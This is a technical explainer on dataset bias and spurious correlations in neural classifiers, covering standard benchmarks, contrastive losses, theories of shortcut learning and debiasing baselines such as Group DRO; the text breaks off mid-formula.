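# Spurious correlations and dataset bias in neural classifiers: debiased and unbiased contrastive learning

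## Dataset bias and contrastive learning: the basic ideas

Dataset bias is a flaw in training data in which some property of the inputs is correlated with the correct answer but plays no part in defining it. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, can then reach high accuracy by using that property alone, but it fails on new data where the correlation no longer holds. Contrastive learning is a family of training methods that compare samples and represent them as vectors, placing similar samples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. This training can preserve or reduce a model's dependence on the correlated property, depending on which samples are treated as similar.

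The usual example of dataset bias is bird photographs, in which gulls and ducks mostly appear over water and woodland birds mostly among trees. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, reproduced this pattern in a controlled dataset called Waterbirds. They pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The label *y* is the class, either waterbird or landbird. The background is the biased attribute *a*, which accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it, since a gull in front of a forest is still a waterbird. The association between background and label is a spurious correlation because it holds in this dataset and fails elsewhere. A decision rule that uses the background instead of the bird is called a shortcut.

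A group contains all samples with the same combination of class and biased attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call a sample bias-aligned if a rule based only on the biased attribute classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. Waterbirds over water and landbirds over land are therefore bias-aligned, while waterbirds over land and landbirds over water are bias-conflicting. They count a dataset as biased when a model can learn to recognise the attribute and the conditional entropy *H*(*y*|*a*), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known, is close to zero. With two equally frequent classes and a background that matches the class in 95% of samples, knowing the background cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits.

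### Average, unbiased and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 such images, 500 of each class, and the background matches the class in 95% of them. The table compares a rule that uses only the background with a rule that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time, regardless of the background.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
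| Waterbirds over land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds over land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds over water | 25 | 0% | 90% |

The background rule classifies 950 of the 1,000 images correctly, which is 95%. It gets all 50 conflicting images wrong. On a balanced test with equally many images from every group it scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Three measures express this. If *A*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on group *g*, *p*<sub>g</sub> the group's share of the training data and |*G*| the number of groups, then

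$$\text{average}=\sum_{g} p_g A_g,\qquad \text{unbiased}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} A_g,\qquad \text{worst-group}=\min_{g} A_g .$$

Average accuracy is the share of correct predictions on an ordinary test set, which usually has the same make-up as the training set. Unbiased accuracy either gives every group equal weight or is measured on test data in which the attribute no longer predicts the class. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule scores 95%, 50% and 0% on these three measures and the bird rule scores 90% on all of them, so choosing between the two by average accuracy would favor the background shortcut.

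### Encoder, head and ordinary training

A neural classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder maps an input to a vector of numbers called the representation. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts both parts to lower a loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

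Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training samples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one sample, *x*<sub>i</sub> the input and *y*<sub>i</sub> its label. In the example above, the conflicting images supply only 50 of the 1,000 terms in that average, and a network tends to pick up the attribute first when it is easier to learn than the class. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds in this way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. A pure background rule would have scored zero there, so the network had learned something about birds as well, but not enough to override the background reliably. A gap of that size still turns up on the benchmark: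 *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a model with 97.3% accuracy on landbirds over land and 56.5% on waterbirds over land.

Dataset bias also affects the learned representation. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network by ERM to classify images of handwritten digits, grouped into five classes and painted in five colours. When colour and class had no association, the representations depended mainly on the class. When the two agreed in 95% of the training images, the representations depended heavily on colour, although colour was not a training target. This is why many debiasing methods modify the encoder rather than only the head.

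### Contrastive training, step by step

Cross-entropy treats each sample separately. A contrastive loss compares one sample, the anchor, with positives, which training should pull towards the anchor, and negatives, which it should push away. Without labels, the positive is usually a second, randomly altered copy of the anchor image, such as a different crop, and the negatives are other images in the batch. When labels are available, images of the anchor's class can serve as positives.

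To compare two samples, an encoder first maps each one to a representation. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), a small projection network then reduces the representation from 2,048 numbers to 128. Normalisation divides the resulting vector by its length, so that every sample lies on a sphere of radius one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A softmax converts the similarities between the anchor and all its candidates into shares, and the loss falls as the positive's share grows.

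van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the standard loss of this kind, InfoNCE. Their own version scored the match between a stretch of signal and its context with a learned matrix. The form in common use today, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, relies on cosine similarity. For an anchor *i* it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k^{-}/\tau)} .$$

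Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the normalised vector of the anchor, *z*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is that of its positive, and *z*<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> is that of the *k*-th of *K* negatives. The dot denotes the dot product, and τ > 0 is the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of *K* + 1 candidates, so InfoNCE is a cross-entropy loss for the task of identifying the positive. If all candidates are equally similar to the anchor, the fraction is 1/(*K* + 1) and the loss is log(*K* + 1).

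The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax separates near from distant candidates. If one negative has cosine similarity 0.75 to the anchor and another has 0.2, the nearer one weighs three times as much in the denominator at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.07, a common setting, it weighs about 2,600 times as much, so the distant negative has practically no effect. Low temperatures therefore concentrate training on hard negatives, which lie close to the anchor. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), which uses τ = 0.07, warns that low temperatures can also make training unstable.

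Khosla and colleagues extended the loss to labelled data. In their supervised contrastive loss, SupCon, all samples of a class are positives for one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{SupCon}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)} .$$

*A*(*i*) is the set of all samples in the batch except the anchor, *P*(*i*) is the subset of *A*(*i*) with the anchor's label, and |*P*(*i*)| is the size of that subset. The index *p* runs over the positives, and *j* over both positives and negatives. The total loss is the sum or average of this quantity over all anchors. Khosla and colleagues put two altered copies of every image into the batch, while *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the same loss for a batch without this doubling. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over positives from outside the logarithm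 to inside it, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. Because the denominator includes every positive, the SupCon loss for an anchor with more than one positive cannot reach zero and stays above log |*P*(*i*)|.

After contrastive training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and train a linear head on its representations with cross-entropy. A biased attribute can therefore influence the classifier both when the encoder forms the representations and when the head learns to use them.

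If the 1,000 bird images form one batch and the anchor is a waterbird over water, 474 of its 499 positives also show water and 475 of its 500 negatives show land. An encoder that sorted images purely by background would therefore correctly separate 949 of the other 999 images into positives and negatives. In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) use the same two terms as Nam and colleagues but apply them to pairs. A sample is bias-aligned relative to an anchor if it shares the anchor's biased attribute, and bias-conflicting if it does not. A landbird over water is thus bias-conflicting with respect to the dataset but bias-aligned relative to a waterbird over water.

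A representation may also contain a property that no later decision uses. Researchers test for its presence with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen representations. In 2018 van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on unlabelled speech with InfoNCE. A linear probe then identified the speaker (out of 251) with 97.4% accuracy and the speech sound (out of 41) with 64.6%. This result shows that speaker identity was easy to read from the representation, but not whether a head trained for some other task would use it.

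### The standard benchmarks

Most of the evidence on debiasing comes from a small set of public datasets.

| Benchmark | Class to predict | Biased attribute | Conflicting training samples | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour of the digit | 0.5–5% | unbiased accuracy |
| Biased-MNIST | digit | colour of the background | 0.1–1% | unbiased accuracy |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image corruption | 0.5–5% | unbiased accuracy |
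| bFFHQ | young or old | gender | 0.5% | accuracy on conflicting samples |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 5% | worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or dark | gender | smallest group 0.9% | worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | no single share | worst of 16 groups |

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues assigned each digit one of ten colours and used that colour, with slight random variation, in 95% to 99.5% of the training images. The percentages in later papers can be approximate. In the "1%" version in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024), 491 of 55,000 images, or 0.89%, have a colour that conflicts with the one assigned to the digit. Biased-MNIST, from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), colours the background instead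 of the digit. An ordinary network scored 100% at every setting on test data with the same bias as the training set. On unbiased data, it scored 89.1% when colour and digit agreed in 99% of training images and 10.4%, roughly chance, when they agreed in 99.9%.

Colored MNIST and Biased-MNIST are easy to confuse, but their results are not interchangeable. At 99% agreement, ordinary training gave 50.3% unbiased accuracy in the Colored MNIST experiments of Nam and colleagues, compared with 89.1% on Biased-MNIST. The colour is in a different position in each dataset, and the networks also differ. The Colored MNIST experiments used a perceptron with three hidden layers, while the Biased-MNIST experiments used a convolutional network.

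Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same method to small photographs of ten kinds of object, pairing each class with one type of image damage. *BiaSwap* (2021), for example, pairs planes with snow and cars with frost. The damage makes the objects harder to recognise even without bias, but that explains only a small part of the errors. Nam and colleagues found 22.7% unbiased accuracy when 99% of training images had the damage paired with their class, and 80.0% when they trained on a version without the correlation.

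bFFHQ consists of real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. *BiaSwap* presents it as a new dataset, with age as the class and gender as the biased attribute: most of the young (10 to 29) are women and most of the old (40 to 59) are men. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, test on its conflicting samples only. With two classes, they argue, half of a balanced test set is bias-aligned, and a biased classifier can still get that half right and inflate its score.

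Papers build "unbiased" test sets in different ways, so their figures for unbiased accuracy are comparable only if the test sets match. Nam and colleagues include equally many images for every pairing of class and attribute. With ten classes, only a tenth of the test set is aligned, and a rule that uses only the attribute would score 10%. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) fills half of its Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets with aligned samples, so the same rule would score 50%. Its bFFHQ test set holds only conflicting samples, so an attribute-only rule would score zero.

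Waterbirds combines birds from CUB, a collection of annotated bird photographs, with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are ocean and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. The training set has 4,795 images, only 56 of which show waterbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class equally between the two backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups with some precision. To report average accuracy, they then weighted each group's result by its share of the training set. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are not directly comparable between two papers if only one used this weighting.

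CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with annotated attributes. The usual task is to distinguish blond from dark hair, with gender as the biased attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Researchers can create more bird images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but they cannot create more images of blond men this way, so estimates for that group depend on the existing images.

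CivilComments is a text dataset with the same problem. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, has about 450,000 online comments. Crowdworkers labeled each comment as toxic or not and marked any demographic identities it mentions. A classifier may flag a harmless comment, whoever wrote it, because it names a minority. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) lists the eight identities as male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each toxicity label gives 16 groups. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that these groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. A comment that mentions none belongs to no group. In the comparison in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ERM had the highest average accuracy of all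 methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the weakest group is non-toxic comments that mention Black people, with 44.0% accuracy.

All seven benchmarks include labels for the biased attribute, so group accuracies are easy to compute. When a dataset lacks these labels, some methods use pseudo-labels, which are a model's estimates of the attribute.

### Two meanings of "debiased"

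The word "debiased" has two separate meanings in work on contrastive learning.

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020), "debiased" refers to a correction for false negatives. When training without labels, a randomly drawn negative may belong to the same class as the anchor. The debiased contrastive loss estimates how much these false negatives contribute to the denominator and subtracts that amount.

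Barbano and colleagues aim to remove a representation's dependence on a biased attribute. Their method makes an anchor's distances to samples that share its attribute similar to its distances to samples that do not, treating positives and negatives separately.

Chuang and colleagues call the standard contrastive loss "biased" and the ideal loss, whose negatives all come from other classes, "unbiased". These terms add to the confusion because neither refers to backgrounds or colours. With correct labels for the 1,000 bird images, SupCon has no false negatives, but an encoder that sorted the images by background would still satisfy 95% of SupCon's comparisons.

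## How a network comes to rely on a biased attribute

Learning a biased attribute can quickly remove much of a network's training loss. The network must then learn anything else from the loss that remains.

### How much loss the shortcut removes

Before training, a two-class network gives each class a probability of about one half, so its cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Suppose the classes are equally frequent, the attribute agrees with the label in a share ρ of the samples, and a predictor sees only the attribute. If it gives probability *q* to the class that the attribute indicates, its average loss is −ρ ln *q* − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = ρ, where it equals

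$$L(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

A predictor that uses only the biased attribute can reduce its loss to 0.199 nats when the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of examples, and to 0.031 nats when it agrees in 99.5%. These are reductions of 71% and 95% from the initial loss.

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and each sample contributes to that slope in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong class. At the start this probability is 0.5 for every sample. In the example of 1,000 birds, once a predictor has fitted the background, the probability is 0.05 for the 950 aligned images and 0.95 for the 50 conflicting ones. The average over all 1,000 images is 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.095, or 19% of its starting value. The last column of the table gives this remaining pull towards an intended feature that identifies the class perfectly.

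| Agreement of attribute and label | Loss of the best attribute-only predictor | Share of initial loss removed | Remaining pull towards the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 53% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 71% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 92% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 0.031 | 95% | 2% |

Although the pull toward the bird is weak, a network that trains for long enough can reach a lower loss by switching to it if the bird always identifies the class. The calculation therefore explains why the network is slow to learn to use the bird, but not why it would permanently prefer the biased attribute.

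The problem is worse when the intended feature is also imperfect. A bird rule that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.199 for the background rule. If the two cues' errors are independent within each class, the best predictor adds their log-odds, which are ln 19 = 2.94 for the background and ln 9 = 2.20 for the bird. Its loss is only 0.119, but the background outweighs the bird whenever they disagree. The predictor therefore makes the same decisions as the background rule and misclassifies every image whose background conflicts with its label. Even so, no predictor using these two cues has a lower loss on data with this bias. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which some dependence on a spurious correlation can improve the test loss as long as the test data come from the same distribution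 as the training data.

### Preference for simple features

The calculation assumes that the network fits the attribute first. One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

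Gradient descent provably gives more weight to a linear feature than to a three-band feature when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data in which each feature predicts the label perfectly. After a few steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, up to logarithmic terms, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. This holds even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much narrower gap than the banded feature does.

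In one experiment, researchers stacked an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in each picture. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. They trained four standard image networks on these pictures, then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of another picture chosen at random. Replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing the vehicles had no effect, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone.

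In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and several seven-band features that were always right. A network that used the banded features could have reached zero error. The trained networks instead scored about 95% on test data, and about 50% once the linear feature was randomised. When trained on data without the linear feature, the same networks reached 100%, so neither their size nor the number of samples had prevented them from learning the bands. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

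These datasets are artificial, and applying the results to photographs requires also assuming that spurious features are usually simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers rely on semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They give a definition and a proof, again for networks with one hidden layer.

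Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, whose images are closer to ordinary ones. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's average output for landbirds on land backgrounds, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background converged much faster than the output for the bird.

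They also derived a condition for this early phase. Let β<sup>s</sup> and β<sup>c</sup> be the strengths of the spurious and intended features, and α the share of aligned samples. If β<sup>s</sup>(2α − 1) > β<sup>c</sup>, the expected loss on conflicting samples is above ln 2 for an initial period, so the model does worse on them than a coin toss. At 95% alignment, the condition is met once the background is about 11% stronger than the bird. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, and it does not establish how long the period lasts in an ordinary network.

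### Suppression of one feature by another

Learning the background first is harmful mainly because it slows the network's learning of the bird. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this process. Once a network classifies most samples correctly using a frequent feature, those samples produce small gradients, so the network learns little about rarer features in the same samples.

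*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the strength of feature *i* in the training data and *z*<sub>j</sub>* the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d z_j^{*}}{d(s_i^{2})}<0,$$

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves this inequality for two features of unequal strength whose learning is weakly coupled, in a two-class task with cross-entropy loss. Like the result of Fazla and Hashemi, the proof treats the network as linear in its parameters.

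In a small experiment showing this effect, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points with a curved boundary. When the experimenters shifted the clouds slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

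The paper also tests the explanation with an intervention called spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty keeps the response to a strong feature from growing so large that the network stops learning the others. The test used a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. ERM scored 23.7% on the test set, and the penalised network scored 68.4%. The penalised network still used colour, as both networks scored 9.4% on blank images with only the reversed colour. However, its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

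This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The dataset has 25% label noise, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicts it about 85% of the time. Relying on colour therefore lowers the training loss, as in the example of the imperfect bird rule. The experimenters also tuned every method with access to the test environment. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

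### Memorisation of the conflicting samples

A network that relies on the background still has to fit the conflicting training images. An overparameterised network, one with far more parameters than it needs to fit the training set, can memorise them individually. Its training error then reaches zero, but it still relies on the background to classify new images.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that increasing model size well beyond the point of zero training error can raise test error on minority groups while lowering the average. In simulations and on two image datasets, the effect depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how clearly the spurious feature indicated the attribute. For a linear model, they traced the effect to a bias towards solutions that memorise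 fewer examples.

In the bird example, the bias favours the shortcut because it leaves fewer images to memorise. A network that uses the background has to memorise the 50 conflicting images, while one that uses the bird rule, which is right 90% of the time, has to memorise 100 images spread over all groups. If every group is cut to 25 images, the background rule gets 50 of the remaining 100 wrong and the bird rule only 10, so the bird rule then requires less memorising. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority samples gave large models low minority error, whereas giving minority samples more weight, which doesn't change the number of images to memorise, did not.

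In the Colored MNIST experiment of *Gradient Starvation*, the ERM network must also have memorised some training images individually. It reached 91.1% accuracy on the training set, although no general rule based on colour and shape could exceed about 85%.

Memorisation needs repeated passes over a fixed training set, whereas simplicity bias and starvation can occur even when a network never sees the same sample twice.

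### A theory of both features: XOR with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, tracked how a single nonlinear network learns both a simple shortcut and a more complex intended feature. Each input consists of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, *y* = −*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither value predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third value, *x*<sub>3</sub>, is the biased attribute. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of conflicting samples. All other values are random noise.

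The network has one hidden layer of *p* neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\,\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x).$$

In the analysis, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once with the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of samples at every step.

Very early in training, each neuron's weight on *x*<sub>3</sub> takes the same sign as its output weight *a*<sub>j</sub>. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on *x*<sub>3</sub> grows exponentially. The weights that detect XOR grow at a comparable relative rate, but their initial increments are smaller by a factor of about √*d*. The network's prediction soon equals *x*<sub>3</sub> for almost every input.

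For most of the remaining training, the shortcut actively holds back the intended feature. Let *w* be a neuron's weight on *x*<sub>3</sub>, η the learning rate, ψ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) the sigmoid function, and γ the average margin, meaning how strongly the shortcut pushes an aligned sample towards its correct class. Each step changes *w* by approximately

$$\Delta w\approx \eta\,w\,\bigl(1-\lambda-\psi(\gamma)\bigr).$$

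As γ rises, the shortcut grows more slowly, but the growth of the XOR weights slows more, shrinking exponentially in γ. Aligned samples, which make up nearly all the data, already have large margins and so produce tiny gradients. A neuron also learns XOR mainly from inputs where the first two values determine whether it activates, and a large weight on *x*<sub>3</sub> makes such inputs rare.

Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − *d*<sup>−C</sup> for a large constant *C*, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − *d*<sup>−C</sup> on aligned samples and at most *d*<sup>−C</sup> on conflicting ones. This happens after a number of steps of order log(*d*)/η, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. As *d* grows, accuracy on conflicting samples tends to zero, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network can learn XOR from an amount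 of data proportional to *d*, up to logarithmic factors, when the shortcut is absent, but fails with that amount when it is present.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The share of conflicting samples λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it shrinks to zero as the dimension grows.
- The initial weights must be small, and the batch size must be much larger than *d* log<sup>6</sup>(*d*)/θ<sup>2</sup>, where θ is the scale of those weights.
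- The number of neurons must lie between log<sup>5</sup>(*d*) and a power of *d*, and the learning rate must be below 1/log<sup>3</sup>(*d*).
- The inputs must be binary, with one intended and one spurious feature, and the network must have two layers.

Because every batch is new, the theorem also excludes memorisation. Suppression alone is enough to produce the failure.

Real datasets have a fixed share λ of conflicting samples, so the shortcut stops growing when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, which means γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the same log-odds that the best attribute-only predictor gives to the background. Once γ exceeds this value, the weight on *x*<sub>3</sub> begins to fall and the suppression eases. In simulations with 100 dimensions and ten neurons, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500 when λ was large enough. Others kept the shortcut, so the network had separate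 parts for the two features. This agrees with experiments in which ERM encoders still contain the intended features even when their heads use them little.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimated how fast this recovery happens for one idealised neuron. The XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), whose first factor is the remaining pull from the loss calculation. The rate is 0.28 at 95% agreement and 0.053 at 99.5%, about a fifth as fast. There is still no full proof for constant λ.

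### Colour and digit information in the representation

The XOR theory predicts that a network trained on a stronger correlation will encode more of the shortcut and less of the intended feature. Zhang and colleagues measured both in their 2022 experiments with coloured digits. They varied the share of training images whose colour matched the class, retrained a LeNet-5 network at each setting, and coloured the test images at random. With five colours, a share of 20% means no correlation.

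At each setting they estimated the mutual information of the last hidden layer with colour and with digit class separately. Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about a property. As the correlation rose, the layer contained more information about colour and less about digit class, and worst-group accuracy dropped. Representations of same-class images with different colours also moved farther apart on average.

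Accuracy fell most sharply when the representation held more information about colour than about the digit, even when it still held a lot about the digit. Encoding the digit was therefore not enough to keep accuracy high on the rare groups. Because the sweep changes only the correlation, it is good evidence that the correlation shapes the representation. It does not distinguish simplicity bias from starvation, since both would produce these curves.

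### Camera traces in large pretrained encoders

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for biased attributes that people cannot see, unlike the obvious one in painted digits. These attributes are traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, a visual counterpart to the scanner and recording-device shortcuts found in medical data. The team trained linear probes on frozen encoders to predict processing settings, such as JPEG compression and resizing, and acquisition settings, such as camera make and aperture.

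To test whether the traces left by JPEG compression and cameras also interfere with recognition, the researchers first classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the encoder's representation. They did this under two conditions. In the first, the test image shared its JPEG setting only with images of its own class, and in the second, only with images of other classes. They call the difference in accuracy distraction, and it would be zero for an encoder that ignored compression. For cameras, they ran a similar test on retrieval of matching photographs.

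Such traces can become shortcuts because they correlate with image content. In Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The association between JPEG settings and classes, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the two datasets differ in many other ways and the training recipes differed slightly.

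A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They defined 22 JPEG settings from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and assigned one setting to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed the training images, varying the probability that an image received its class's setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. With no correlation, a probe predicted the JPEG setting at close to chance level. As the correlation rose, so did the probe's accuracy and the distraction. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed with the same class-specific settings, because the network had come to rely on compression at the expense of object recognition.

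Only JPEG settings had been manipulated, but probes for resizing, camera make and aperture also improved, which suggests that the network had become sensitive to low-level traces in general. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original data, these traces faded in the deeper layers, whereas under a strong correlation they became easier to detect with depth.

A further experiment used captions instead of class labels, with three subsets of 6.4 million images each from Re-LAION-2B. The correlation between camera settings and caption topics, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three subsets. Encoders trained with CLIP's contrastive loss, which matches images to captions, showed the most distraction and the poorest object recognition on the subset with the strongest correlation, though the probe results were less clear.

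An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k carries these traces even without added correlations. The table compares it with versions that use stronger image alterations during training (colour changes, blur and greyscale), an extra linear layer trained afterwards to hide JPEG settings, or both.

| Measure | Untreated | Alterations | Extra layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG (6 options) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
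| Probe accuracy, resizing (3 options) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe accuracy, camera make (9 options) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG, points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing, points | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type, points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Object accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Guessing would be right about 17% of the time for JPEG and 33% for resizing. The interference in the untreated network is only a few percentage points. The treatments reduce it but lower object accuracy by one to two points. Stronger alterations also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%.

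The extra layer also reduced sensitivity in large released encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The DINO family, which learns without labels or captions by matching altered views of the same image, was less sensitive to the traces than the others but still affected by them. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the remaining sensitivity to the matching task, because traces shared by two views of one photograph help the model identify them as a pair.

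## Debiasing without contrastive training

Ordinary training favours a shortcut because the samples that conflict with it contribute little to the average loss. The usual alternatives to contrastive training counter this by reweighting samples, erasing the biased attribute from the representation, refitting the classification head or choosing different training data. Papers on contrastive debiasing use these methods as baselines. The methods differ most in how much researchers must know about the biased attribute beforehand.

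### Group reweighting and Group DRO

If every training sample has a label for its biased attribute, the simplest correction is to weight each sample by the inverse of its group's share of the data. In the example of 1,000 birds, an image from a conflicting group counts 19 times as much as one from an aligned group, and the background no longer predicts the class in the weighted data. Sampling every group with equal probability has the same effect on average.

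Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

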